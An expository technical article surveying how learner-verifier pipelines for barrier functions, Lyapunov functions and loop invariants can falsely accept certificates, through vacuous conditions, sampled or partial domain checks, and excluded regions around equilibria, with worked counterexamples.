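# How soundness has failed in learner–verifier certificate pipelines

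## What acceptance of a certificate is supposed to establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system behaves as required in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases tried. The system may be a program that has to return the right answer for every input, or a controller that has to keep an aircraft inside a safe region. The proof often rests on a certificate, which is a mathematical object, usually a formula or a function, whose stated conditions together imply the required property. Certificates save work because their conditions concern single states and single steps, so the verifier doesn't have to examine every possible run of the system, of which there are usually infinitely many.

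Finding a certificate is the hard part. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that although the theory of Lyapunov functions, the best-known kind, is more than a century old, engineers who design one by hand still depend on intuition and some luck. In a learner–verifier pipeline, an untrusted program called the learner, usually a trained neural network or a language model, proposes a candidate certificate. A second program, the verifier, checks the candidate and accepts it, rejects it or gives no answer. Nobody has to trust the learner as long as the verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false claim. A false acceptance occurs when the pipeline accepts a certificate for a claim that is false or that nobody has established. False acceptances have occurred in control engineering, in the verification of neural networks and in program proofs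 written by language models.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Many of these pipelines run as a loop: guess a solution, check it, and use each failed check to improve the next guess. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) traces this loop to work by Solar-Lezama and colleagues on filling in the missing parts of programs.

*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) describes such a loop for barrier functions, which prove that a system stays out of an unsafe region. The learner starts with 500 or 1,000 sample states and trains a small neural network with a loss that penalizes violations of the certificate's conditions at those states. The program then writes the network out as a formula, and the verifier searches the whole continuous domain for a counterexample, a state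 at which some condition fails. If it finds one, the loop adds that state and a cloud of points around it to the samples and trains again. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out. None of the eight test systems took more than eight rounds in the main experiment. An earlier method, which sampled the domain evenly and verified only once at the end, needed between 65,000 and about two million samples on the four systems that both methods handled.

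Good behaviour on samples is not grounds for accepting a certificate. Peruffo and colleagues saw why during training, when the network could lower its loss by moving the boundary it was supposed to respect to a place with no samples, which left the condition there untested.

A language model can take the learner's place. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the system, and it returns a formula for the certificate and, where the system needs one, a controller. They first check the formula at sampled states, which takes little compute and quickly rules out bad candidates. They must still formally verify every condition afterwards.

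### The conditions for three certificates

A loop invariant is a statement about a program's variables that holds every time execution reaches the top of a loop. Write P for what is true before the loop, G for the test that keeps the loop going, S for the loop's body and Q for what should be true afterwards. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, whose system takes its invariants from language models, state the standard rule. An invariant I proves Q if three conditions hold:

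- start: P implies I;
- preservation: if I and G hold before S runs, then I holds after it;
- exit: I together with "not G" implies Q.

Take a loop that should compute 2n by repeated addition, for a whole number n that is at least 0:

```
i := 0; s := 0
while i < n do
    s := s + 2
    i := i + 1
```

The goal Q is s = 2n, and a suitable invariant is "s = 2i and i ≤ n". At the start both i and s are 0, so s = 2i, and i ≤ n because n is at least 0. If s = 2i and i < n before an iteration, the body raises i to i + 1 and s to 2i + 2, which is 2(i + 1), and i + 1 is at most n because i was a whole number below n. When the loop exits, i ≤ n holds and i < n does not, so i = n and s = 2n.

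The statement "s = 2i" alone passes the first two conditions but fails the third, because it allows a final state such as n = 3, i = 5, s = 10. The statement "s is not 7" is true in every run, since s is always even, but it fails preservation because one more step from s = 5 gives 7. The verifier is right to reject this candidate even though the program never reaches s = 5, which shows that a counterexample to a certificate's condition need not disprove the claim.

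The rule's three conditions prove that the answer is right if the loop ends, but not that the loop ends. If the loop's body is empty, for example, the invariant still passes all three, but the program runs forever for any n above 0. Proving that the loop ends requires a separate certificate, a ranking function, whose value falls towards a minimum with every step.

For physical systems the state x is usually a list of real numbers that changes by a law x′ = f(x). An equilibrium x* is a state at which the system stays put. A Lyapunov function V proves that trajectories near x* settle there. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give its conditions over a domain X:

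- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in X;
- V′(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x in X.

V′ is the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and it can be computed from V and f without solving for a trajectory. V behaves like the energy of a system with friction, decreasing until the system comes to rest at the lowest point. The strict inequality V′ < 0 matters because with V′ ≤ 0 the theorem guarantees only that trajectories starting close to the equilibrium stay close. For example, the frictionless oscillator x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = −x₁ has V′ = 0 everywhere for V = x₁² + x₂², and its state circles the equilibrium forever.

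The guarantee also depends on the domain X. For x′ = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate is V′ = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x lies strictly between −1 and 1 and is not 0. All three conditions hold on that interval, yet a trajectory that starts at 2 grows without limit. In more than one dimension, a trajectory can even start inside the domain and leave it while V decreases the whole time, and nobody has checked the conditions outside the domain. So a Lyapunov function proves only that some region of attraction exists, as Edwards and colleagues stress. To show that trajectories from a given set of starting states converge, one also needs a number β such that the set {V ≤ β} contains those states and lies inside X, with the conditions holding throughout it. Dawson and colleagues state the theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which assumes that trajectories stay in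 it.

A barrier function B proves safety. In the version that Edwards and colleagues use:

- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state;
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state;
- B′(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

Suppose a trajectory ran from an initial state to an unsafe one. B would go from zero or below to above zero, so at some moment it would equal zero and be about to turn positive. B cannot be falling at that moment, but the third condition requires it to be, so no such trajectory exists.

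In *Vector Barrier Certificates and Comparison Systems*, Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues give both this condition and a second valid one, which requires B′ ≤ 0 everywhere in the domain. Requiring B′ ≤ 0 only where B = 0 is not enough. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019) give a one-variable counterexample to this weaker condition in *Characterizing Safety*. With the signs used here, it is the system x′ = −1 with B = −x³. B is zero only at x = 0, where B′ = 3x² is also zero, so the weaker condition holds. Yet the state moves from x = 1, where B is negative, to x = −1, where B is positive. Peruffo and colleagues state the weaker condition in their 2020 paper and build the verifier's query from it. Their training rewards a strictly negative B′ near the boundary, so it is unlikely to produce such a degenerate function, but the verifier would accept one. The 2023 framework, by two of the same researchers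 with Edwards, uses the strict inequality.

### How a verifier reaches its verdict

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. To verify that a condition holds for all states, the pipeline has the solver search for a state that violates it. For a barrier function B, the solver checks whether some state x in the domain is initial with B(x) > 0, is unsafe with B(x) ≤ 0, or has B(x) = 0 and B′(x) ≥ 0. The answer "sat" means that such a state exists, and the solver usually supplies it. The answer "unsat" means that no such state exists, so the conditions hold throughout the domain and count as proved. The answer "unknown", which often results from a time limit, leaves the question open.

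A neural network verifier tries to prove something about a network's outputs for every input in a region, often by calculating guaranteed bounds. Edwards and colleagues illustrate SMT solving with a network of two neurons, g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2, and the claim that g is never negative for x ≥ 0. The same network also illustrates bounds. For x between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.965 and the second's between 0 and 0.762. The worst combination gives a lower bound of −0.785 on g, which is valid but too loose to prove the claim, since the true minimum is about 0.179. The bound is loose because it pairs the first neuron's lowest value with the second's highest, which occur at different x.

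Pushing ranges through a network layer by layer in this way is bound propagation. When the bound is too loose to settle the claim, the verifier splits the region and bounds each part separately, a procedure known as branch and bound. Splitting the interval at 0.5, and its left half again at 0.25, is enough here:

| Range of x | Guaranteed lower bound on g | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.785 | no, split |
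| 0 to 0.5 | −0.024 | no, split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.120 | yes |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.356 | yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.113 | yes |
| 1 and above | 0.5 | yes |

The settled rows cover every x ≥ 0, so the claim holds. Practical tools use linear bounds instead of plain ranges, and for networks of on–off units they often split the problem into cases by whether a unit is on or off. The proof is valid only if the pieces cover the whole region and every rounding goes in the safe direction.

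Wei and colleagues define a verifier as sound if, whenever it returns "proved" for a property of a program, every run of the program satisfies that property. They require "refuted" answers to be correct too, but they place no requirement on "inconclusive", so a sound verifier may fail to prove any number of true claims. For each proposed invariant, their system uses the verifier to check whether the invariant holds and whether the target property follows if the invariant is assumed. Success on the second check alone does not prove the target property, so the system records the attempt as inconclusive.

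Some solvers give a fourth answer. dReal, an SMT solver that handles sines and exponentials, can return "δ-sat", which means that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution, though the original query may have none. Its "unsat" is still exact, so a spurious counterexample slows a synthesis loop but doesn't make the proof unsound.

One example from Cao and colleagues involves several of these outcomes. The system has two variables, a cosine term and two bounded control inputs. The language model proposed a controller and a barrier which, with the signs used above, is B = x₁² + x₂² − 1, so it is zero on the unit circle. SMT solvers returned "unsat" for three of the four conditions, those on the controller's limits, the initial states and the unsafe states. Four solvers failed to settle the remaining condition, on B′. Two could not handle the cosine, dReal needed a bounded domain,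 which this problem lacks, and the fourth reached its 30-second limit. The pipeline then passed the unchanged statement to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted core checks every step. On the third attempt, Lean accepted a proof that B′ is at most −3/10 on the circle. Across the 81 certificates that the full system verified, 21 of the 296 conditions first ended in a δ-sat or a timeout, and all 21 turned out to be true.

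### What else has to be true

An "unsat" for every condition settles only whether those particular formulas can be satisfied. Acceptance establishes the claim people care about only if six further requirements are all met.

1. The specification, the formal statement of what is to be proved, has to say what people mean. Edwards and colleagues define a "reach while avoid" property under which a trajectory reaches its goal and stays out of the unsafe set until then. Afterwards it may leave the goal and enter the unsafe set, and someone who takes "avoid" to mean "avoid for good" has a proof of something else.
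2. The model has to match the system. A certificate concerns the equations or the program text that the verifier received. Abate notes that models of physical systems often have imprecisely known parameters, and that engineers may know an AI component inside one only through its inputs and outputs.
3. The conditions have to imply the claim. The mixed barrier condition fails here. Cao and colleagues guard against this by proving in Lean, for each type of certificate, that its conditions yield the property.
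4. The check has to cover the whole domain of the claim. Samples do not cover it, and neither does a search that leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which many published pipelines do because solvers struggle there.
5. The encoding and the arithmetic have to be right. The formula in the solver must describe the certificate that people go on to use, and rounding must not hide a violation. The tool of Edwards and colleagues rounds the network's coefficients before verification, so the solver checks the rounded function; rounding afterwards would produce a function that nobody had checked.
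6. Whoever reads the verdict has to read it correctly. Only "unsat" on every condition is a proof. A timeout, a δ-sat or a crash is not.

When one of these fails, the resulting false acceptance takes one of two forms. In the first, the pipeline accepts a certificate that violates its own conditions somewhere, or that nobody has shown to satisfy them. Gaps in coverage, faulty encodings, rounding and misread verdicts cause this. A stricter check of the same conditions can expose such cases. When Cao and colleagues re-examined 19 certificates that other tools had accepted under looser conditions, 11 passed.

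In the second form, every condition holds, but the certificate proves less than people claimed. This happens when the specification says too little, the model differs from the system, or the conditions are too weak to imply the property. Repeating the check does not help, because even a perfect verifier would accept the certificate again. For B = −x³, it would confirm each time that B′ is zero at x = 0, yet the system starting at x = 1 reaches x = −1 after two units of time.

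## Conditions that a useless certificate also satisfies

A useless certificate can satisfy conditions that are strong enough to imply the property, because those conditions may have nothing to apply to. A statement of the form "every x in S satisfies P" is vacuously true when S is empty, since only an x in S that violates P could make it false. An SMT solver that searches an empty S for a violation returns "unsat", just as it does when S is infinite and all its members satisfy P, so the verdict alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

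### Constant barrier functions

Take a tank 10 metres deep. The water level x starts between 2 and 3 metres, and any level of 9 or more is unsafe. The pump never stops, so x′ = 1 and the level becomes unsafe within seven units of time. No barrier function can satisfy the conditions for this system. But suppose that whoever encodes the problem swaps two bounds and writes the initial set as "x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 2", which no number satisfies. The constant function B = 1 now passes every check:

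- B ≤ 0 at every initial state, because there are none;
- B > 0 at every unsafe state, because B is 1 everywhere;
- B′ < 0 wherever B = 0, because B is never 0.

If the unsafe set is empty, the constant B = −1 passes as a certificate. A unit error can cause this. If the domain is in metres and someone enters the unsafe set in centimetres, as "x ≥ 900", no level in the domain is unsafe. B is then negative at every initial state, and there are no unsafe states where it must be positive. It also never equals 0, so the condition on the dynamics at B = 0 never applies, and B = −1 would pass for any system. The verifier is still sound, because in the problem it received no trajectory leads from an initial state to an unsafe one.

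Requiring both sets to be nonempty rules out every constant B, because B must then be zero or less at one state and positive at another. If the domain is also connected, a continuous B must equal zero somewhere in it, so the condition on B′ applies to at least one state. Making the condition on B′ stricter instead would not help, because there would still be no state where it applied.

In training, Peruffo and colleagues found that the network could satisfy a condition vacuously over a finite set of samples. Whatever width they gave the band around B = 0, the network left no samples in it, until they rewarded samples there that met the condition instead of penalizing those that violated it. Their verifier searches the whole boundary, so an empty band could not by itself cause a false acceptance.

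### Zero Lyapunov functions and empty safe sets

The function V = 0 satisfies the weakened Lyapunov conditions V(x*) = 0, V ≥ 0 and V′ ≤ 0 for every system, including x′ = x, whose state moves away from 0. Weakening the conditions is tempting because numerical optimizers handle "≥" more easily than ">". V = 0 fails the strict conditions, which require V to be positive away from the equilibrium.

Even strict conditions do not set a minimum size for the guaranteed region {V ≤ β}. If β = 0, the region contains only the equilibrium, and the certificate guarantees only that a trajectory starting at the equilibrium converges to it. This is true of any equilibrium, stable or not.

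Control barrier functions, which engineers use when the system still has a free control input u, have the same gap. A control barrier function h marks out a safe set {h ≥ 0}, so its sign is the opposite of B's. It must guarantee that some allowed input always keeps the state inside that set. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) requires that the set lie within the region the user regards as safe, and that a suitable input exist at every state on the set's boundary. The constant h = −1 meets both requirements, because an empty set lies within every region and has no boundary. The paper also calls a control policy safe if it keeps trajectories inside some set within the safe region. Read literally, this definition makes every policy safe, because the empty set satisfies it.

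Nothing suggests that their own networks were degenerate. Their method lists the linear pieces of the network that touch the boundary. An empty set would have produced none, but the method found between 4 and 207,405 in each test.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard definition, which requires the best available input at every state of the domain to make h′ at least −α(h), where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The constant h = −1 fails this test because h′ is 0 while −α(−1) is positive. On an unbounded domain, however, some functions with an empty safe set still pass. For x′ = 1 and α(r) = r, the function h = −e^(−x) is negative everywhere, yet h′ = e^(−x), which is exactly the required value.

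### Probability bounds

For systems with random disturbances, a barrier function B gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, require B to be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 at unsafe states. If γ is an upper bound on B over the initial states and c is the most that B can grow on average in one step, then the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − (γ + cH).

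The constant B = 1 satisfies every condition for every system, with γ = 1 and c = 0, but it only guarantees a safety probability of at least 0. A certificate that gives a useful bound over a short horizon can also give a trivial one over a longer horizon. With γ = 0.05 and c = 0.001, the lower bound on the safety probability is 85% for 100 steps but −5% for 1,000 steps.

Such empty bounds occur in practice. Mathiesen and colleagues report that, on a model of a vehicle's motion, an established method that searches for polynomial barriers either returned a bound of 0% or ran out of computing resources, while their neural barrier certified 87%. The 0% did no harm because it was reported as a number alongside the certificate, but a pipeline that reported only "barrier found" would have hidden it.

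### The invariants "false" and "true"

In program proofs, the empty set usually comes from a precondition that contradicts itself. Suppose someone wants to exclude n = 0 and writes "n > 0 and n < 0" instead of "n > 0 or n < 0". The invariant "false", which holds in no state, then meets all three conditions of the loop rule. The precondition implies it, because no state satisfies the precondition. The loop body preserves it, because it never holds at the start of an iteration. And it implies any goal, so the verifier will prove both that the loop returns 2n and that it doesn't. If some input satisfied the precondition, "false" would fail the first condition. The danger is greater when a language model writes both the precondition and the invariant.

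The invariant "true" holds in every state, so it passes the start and preservation conditions for every program, but it normally fails the exit condition. For the loop that computes 2n, "true" would allow a final state with n = 3, i = 3 and s = 0. It passes the exit condition only if the goal follows from the loop having stopped. If the goal of that loop were only i ≥ n, "true" would be a sufficient invariant.

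Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Automated Loop Invariant Generation for Complex Programs with Large Language Models*, write that the language models they used frequently produced "true" and other weak invariants, though they give no count. Their tool, ACInv, therefore has a language model judge each invariant, then prompts a model to strengthen the ones judged correct and weaken the others. Neither the weak invariants nor the model's judgments threaten soundness as long as a verifier checks the exit condition. A pipeline that only confirms that the invariant holds would accept "true" for every loop.

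### Margins, extra queries and vacuity detection

The usual defence against flat functions such as V = 0 is a strictness margin, which replaces "less than 0" with "less than −ε" for some small positive ε. *PolarNet* (2026) describes the common form, in which the training loss stays above zero until V′ is below −ε. A margin on V′ alone is easy to meet by rescaling, since multiplying V by 1,000 also multiplies V′ by 1,000. The margin also cannot hold close to the equilibrium, where V′ goes to zero, which is one reason pipelines leave a small region there unchecked.

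Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, combine a margin on the decrease of V with a lower bound on V that grows with distance from the equilibrium, up to a cap. They also test network designs that make V positive by construction. In one, V is a network's output, shifted and with negative values set to zero, plus a small multiple of the distance from the equilibrium. V is then positive away from the equilibrium for any weights, so it cannot be zero everywhere, and the verifier only has to check the decrease.

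Margins do nothing about empty sets, which call for additional queries to the solver. In an ordinary check "unsat" is the good answer, but in these "sat" is:

| Certificate | The solver searches for | "Unsat" means |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | an initial state in the domain | B = 1 would pass |
| Barrier function | an unsafe state in the domain | B = −1 would pass |
| Control barrier function | a state with h ≥ 0 | the safe set is empty |
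| Lyapunov function | a state other than x* with V ≤ β | the region is only the equilibrium |
| Loop invariant | an input that meets the precondition | "false" would pass |

These queries usually take little compute, and often they need no solver, because a person can answer them by substituting one concrete state into the formulas. Substitution is also safer with dReal, whose δ-sat result may hold only for the loosened query.

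Hardware engineers automated this kind of test in the 1990s. In model checking, a program checks every reachable state of a design against a formula about its behaviour over time. For example, a design that never issues a request vacuously satisfies the formula "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement". In 1997, Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh gave a procedure for detecting this, which replaces part of the formula with something impossible and checks again. If "every request is followed by something impossible" also passes, there are no requests. For a barrier function, the same method replaces "B ≤ 0 at every initial state" with "false at every initial state", and an "unsat" then shows that there are no initial states. The first query in the table is the same test.

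The IBM group reported that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, a figure quoted in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010). This was one laboratory's experience with designs that nobody had debugged yet, and it would be wrong to apply the figure to learned certificates, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable rate. The group also said that vacuous passes always point to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment. However, *Vacuity in practice* by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, whose first author also worked on the 1997 procedure, notes that according to later studies users do not regard every vacuity as a problem.

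*Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on the software that runs AI agents, reports that commercial model checkers now run vacuity checks as a standard step after a pass. It finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks and test suites that decide whether an agent's work is complete.

### Regions that are nearly empty

A single state satisfies a non-emptiness query, so a certificate can pass it and still cover almost nothing. Training pushes towards smaller regions, because they have fewer states at which a condition can fail. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the region may collapse towards the equilibrium if the learner trains only on states outside it. *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) likewise reports that pushing harder for the barrier conditions during training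 makes the safe set smaller.

There seems to be no published case of a verifier accepting a learned barrier or Lyapunov function whose region was completely empty. Perhaps people who find one correct the encoding and don't write it up. Published examples of small regions are easier to find. In *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022) trained a control barrier function for a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables. They tested it on samples but did not formally verify it. Of 2.5 million random states, about 143 fell inside the safe set, or 0.0057% of the domain. Adding a training term that rewards volume increased this to 0.019%. They also built one user-chosen state into the formula for the safe set so that it could never be empty, and they note that a simpler design would lose this guarantee.

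Such percentages look worse than they are, because a ten-dimensional box that spans 42.5% of the domain in every direction also fills only 0.019% of it. A larger set is also not always better. A hand-designed function in the same study had a safe set about 54 times as large, but at a fifth of the sampled boundary states, no allowed input could keep the system inside the set. For the learned function, this happened at 1% of the sampled boundary states.

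For Lyapunov functions, Li and colleagues obtained regions of attraction 5 to 150,000 times as large as those of earlier methods on the same benchmarks. Some of the earlier regions must therefore have been a tiny fraction of what was achievable. Each method also trains its own controller, however, so the ratios don't measure the effect of the certificate alone. Li and colleagues' region for a cart balancing a pole still took up less than 1% of the training domain.

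A certificate can be verified over a large domain and still prove only a small region of attraction. For an inverted pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli verified the decrease of V over a square of area 576 in the state space, apart from a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The resulting region of attraction had an average area of 132 (23% of the square) for their best network design and 25 (4%) for their worst. Both designs passed verification in all five training runs, so success rates alone would not distinguish them. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also count failed runs as regions of size zero, so another design that failed in one run out of five averaged 33.6. Leaving out the failure would have raised its average to 42.0.

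## Checks that cover only sampled points or part of the domain

Some pipelines check a certificate's conditions only at a finite set of points. Others check them everywhere except in a small ball around the equilibrium. A certificate that passes either check may still violate its conditions at a state the check left out.

### Finite samples

Suppose a condition requires h(x) < 0 for every x between 0 and 1, and a program evaluates h at the 501 points 0, 0.002, 0.004, …, 1. The function h(x) = sin²(500πx) − 0.5 equals −0.5 at all of these points but is positive on half of the interval. The constant function h = −0.5 gives the same 501 values and satisfies the condition, so the values alone cannot show whether a certificate is valid. Trained networks rarely oscillate as quickly as the first function.

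Random samples have the same weakness, and a violation can matter even if it occupies almost none of the domain. In the earlier example, B = −x³ with x′ = −1, the strict barrier condition fails only at x = 0. A random sample hits that state with probability zero, but every trajectory from x = 1 to x = −1 passes through it.

Test runs of a program are samples too. Wei and colleagues criticize the first evaluation of language models on loop invariants, published by Pei and colleagues in 2023, for comparing each proposed invariant with the output of Daikon. Daikon runs a program on test inputs and reports properties that held in every run. If the tests of the loop that computes 2n use only n = 1, 2 and 3, then "s ≤ 6" holds in every run, although n = 4 gives s = 8, so the comparison can accept a false invariant. It can also reject a correct one, such as a ≥ 1 when Daikon reports a > 0, which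 means the same for whole numbers. These errors distorted the models' scores but did not lead anyone to accept a faulty program. Wei and colleagues instead use a verifier, which confirmed 342 invariants from the weakest of nine models and 710 from the strongest on their own 866 programs.

### Lipschitz bounds and the size of the grid

A finite check becomes a proof if one also has a bound on how fast h can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states. Suppose h has Lipschitz constant L, every state in the domain lies within τ of some grid point, and h is below −Lτ at every grid point. Then h at any state is at most Lτ higher than at the nearest grid point, so h is below 0 on the whole domain.

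With grid spacing t in n dimensions, the states farthest from the grid are t√n/2 away, so the required margin is Lt√n/2. In the sine example, L is 500π (about 1,571) and the largest distance to the grid, τ, is 0.001, so the required margin is about 1.57. The rule correctly rejects h because h is only 0.5 below zero at the grid points.

The cost lies in the number of points. For a domain that runs from −1 to 1 in every dimension, the rule requires:

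| Lipschitz constant | Margin at the grid points | Points in 2 dimensions | Points in 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 225 | 244 million |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 20,000 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1 | 0.0001 | about 200 million | about 2 × 10²⁶ |

L must also be a proven upper bound. For many networks, the product of the weight matrices' norms is such a bound, but it is often far above the true value, and each tenfold increase in L multiplies the number of points in the six-dimensional grid by a million. Estimating L from samples takes less computation, but the estimate may be too low, and the check can then miss violations between grid points.

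Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) state the rule correctly in *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* but use numbers that cannot satisfy it. They trained controllers together with barrier functions and Lyapunov-like functions for several systems, including a drone with six state variables, and they describe the resulting policies as provably safe. To verify the certificates, they checked 500 points in each set and used a margin of 0.0001 throughout. They also report that margins between 0.1 and 0.00001 led to the same learned functions, but under the rule, L and τ determine the margin.

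The drone's domain is the six-dimensional box from the table. Wherever the 500 points are placed in it, some state lies at least 0.54 from the nearest point, because 500 balls with a smaller radius have less total volume than the box. The margin of 0.0001 is therefore large enough only if L is below 0.0002. With such a small L, the value of the condition would vary by less than 0.001 across the box.

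The rule cannot succeed on any grid for their Lyapunov-like function V, which is a sum of squares and must satisfy V′ + V ≤ 0. A valid V must equal 0 somewhere in the goal region. Its gradient is also 0 there, so V′ + V = 0. At the nearest grid point, V′ + V is therefore at least −Lτ, which fails the test. Any valid certificate that passed did so because the margin was smaller than Lτ.

Their training loss doesn't ensure that the conditions hold at every sample either. It averages each condition over the samples before applying the penalty, so a violation at one sample can be canceled by another sample that satisfies the condition by a wide margin. In simulation, the policies trained with both certificates kept the plotted trajectories out of the unsafe sets. These policies may well be safe, but the 500-point check does not prove it.

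### Statistical guarantees

Random samples support a claim about typical states, which is weaker than a safety or stability claim about all states. If none of N independent random states violates a condition, then with 95% confidence the chance that another random state violates it is below about 3/N.

In *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, Liu (2026) tested a Lyapunov function for a ten-dimensional system at 2²⁰ random states, about a million. Half of them fell inside the candidate region of attraction, and all of those met the decrease condition with a margin. The condition also held at another 2¹⁸ points very close to the equilibrium. Liu calls the result numerical evidence, not a verified certificate.

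The caution is justified, because a million points are sparse in ten dimensions. If they were spread uniformly at random, a cube a quarter as wide as the domain in every dimension would contain about one point on average, and the chance of it containing none would be more than a third. Liu's points are denser towards the centre, so the outer parts of the domain are covered even more sparsely.

Some neural network verifiers also give statistical answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool NNV, which normally computes a set certain to contain all the network's outputs. For large networks, NNV also has a mode based on conformal prediction, which gives only probabilistic guarantees. In its simplest form, conformal prediction draws N random inputs, calculates a score for each and uses the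 largest score as a bound. The score of a new input drawn the same way exceeds the bound with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or 0.01% for N = 9,999. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for a bad input, because that input is not drawn at random.

SobolBox, another tool in the competition, spreads sample points evenly through the input region and improves the most extreme outputs by local search. An SMT solver then checks the property against the smallest and largest outputs found. The solver's reasoning is exact, but it can miss a violation because the true minimum may be lower than the smallest output found. The tool's own description calls its "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition scores all claims that a property holds in the same way, so a statistical "unsat" counts the same as a proof unless someone finds a counterexample.

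### The ball around the equilibrium

SMT solvers cover a continuous domain without sampling, but they struggle close to an equilibrium, where V′ is negative by only a tiny amount.

dReal's tolerance δ is what makes such problems decidable, as *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains, but it also lets a search for V′ ≥ 0 return a state where V′ is merely above −δ. For the system x′ = −x and V = x², which satisfy every condition, V′ is −2x². With δ = 10⁻⁶, every state within 0.0007 of the equilibrium is then a possible counterexample. A smaller δ shrinks this set but never empties it.

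Spurious counterexamples near the equilibrium can prevent the synthesis loop from ever finishing, because no amount of training removes them. Elsewhere they only slow the loop. Neural network verifiers have the same difficulty near the equilibrium, because the bounds they calculate there are rarely tight enough to exclude 0.

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) dealt with this in *Neural Lyapunov Control* by excluding a ball of radius ε around the equilibrium from dReal's search. They argue that states inside the ball correspond to "physically insignificant" disturbances, and that the ball does not affect the regions of attraction outside it. Many later papers do the same.

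Excluding a ball around the origin can hide instability inside it. For example, take x′ = 0.01x − x³ and V = x², which gives V′ = 2x²(0.01 − x²). This is negative whenever |x| is above 0.1. If the pipeline excludes the ball |x| < 0.11, V′ is at most −0.00005 at every remaining state, so dReal with δ = 10⁻⁶ returns "unsat". But the origin is unstable. Nonzero states near it grow roughly like e^(0.01t) at first and eventually settle at 0.1 or −0.1.

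Simulation might not reveal the problem either. A trajectory that starts at 0.001 reaches only 0.0011 after 10 units of time and takes about 530 units to reach 0.09. Making the ball smaller does not rule out such cases, because for any radius r, the system x′ = (r²/2)x − x³ also passes every check outside the ball and is unstable inside it.

### What the check outside the ball proves

If V decreases everywhere outside the ball, a trajectory that starts in a suitable level set of V reaches the ball in finite time. Inside the ball V may increase, so the trajectory can leave again. It then stays within the smallest level set that contains the ball, which may be much larger than the ball.

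Huang, Li and Yin (2026), in *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, claim more than this. They exclude a ball from the search, citing arithmetic underflow near the equilibrium, and conclude that every trajectory will enter the ball and remain there. They call this practical stability. A system with a single mode is enough to refute the "remain" part. Writing |x|² for x₁² + x₂², let

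- x₁′ = 10x₂ + (0.01 − |x|²)x₁
- x₂′ = −x₁/10 + (0.01 − |x|²)x₂

and V = x₁² + 100x₂². Then V′ = 2(0.01 − |x|²)V, so both Lyapunov conditions hold everywhere outside a ball of radius 0.11. But every trajectory, apart from the one that rests at the origin, settles into a loop that reaches x₁ = 0.14 on one side and −0.14 on the other, so it leaves the ball twice in every round. The level set that the check does guarantee extends to x₁ = ±1.1, ten times the radius of the ball.

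*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) states the guarantee more carefully, for systems that move in steps. It uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far one step can carry the state out of the ball, and concludes that the trajectory stays in a level set whose size is proportional to ε. One can therefore prove convergence as close to the equilibrium as desired by choosing a small enough ε, but each verifier run proves it only for the chosen ε.

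This weaker property is called ε-stability. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) credits the definition to Gao and colleagues in 2019, who wanted stability proofs that tolerate numerical error, and shows that it is a special case of a general notion of stability. ε-stability is often enough for real machines, because sensors and motors have limited precision. An engineer who wants a drone to hover within a centimetre of a point doesn't need a proof that it converges exactly to that point.

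A false acceptance occurs when a claim omits the ε-ball that the check excluded. The 2025 survey describes the method of Chang, Roohi and Gao as "guaranteeing the stability of the associated controller" once dReal finds no counterexample outside the ball. The system x′ = 0.01x − x³ would pass the same check with a ball of radius greater than 0.1, although its origin is unstable. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) object in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* that such certificates do not establish asymptotic stability, which requires trajectories that start near the equilibrium to stay near it and converge to it.

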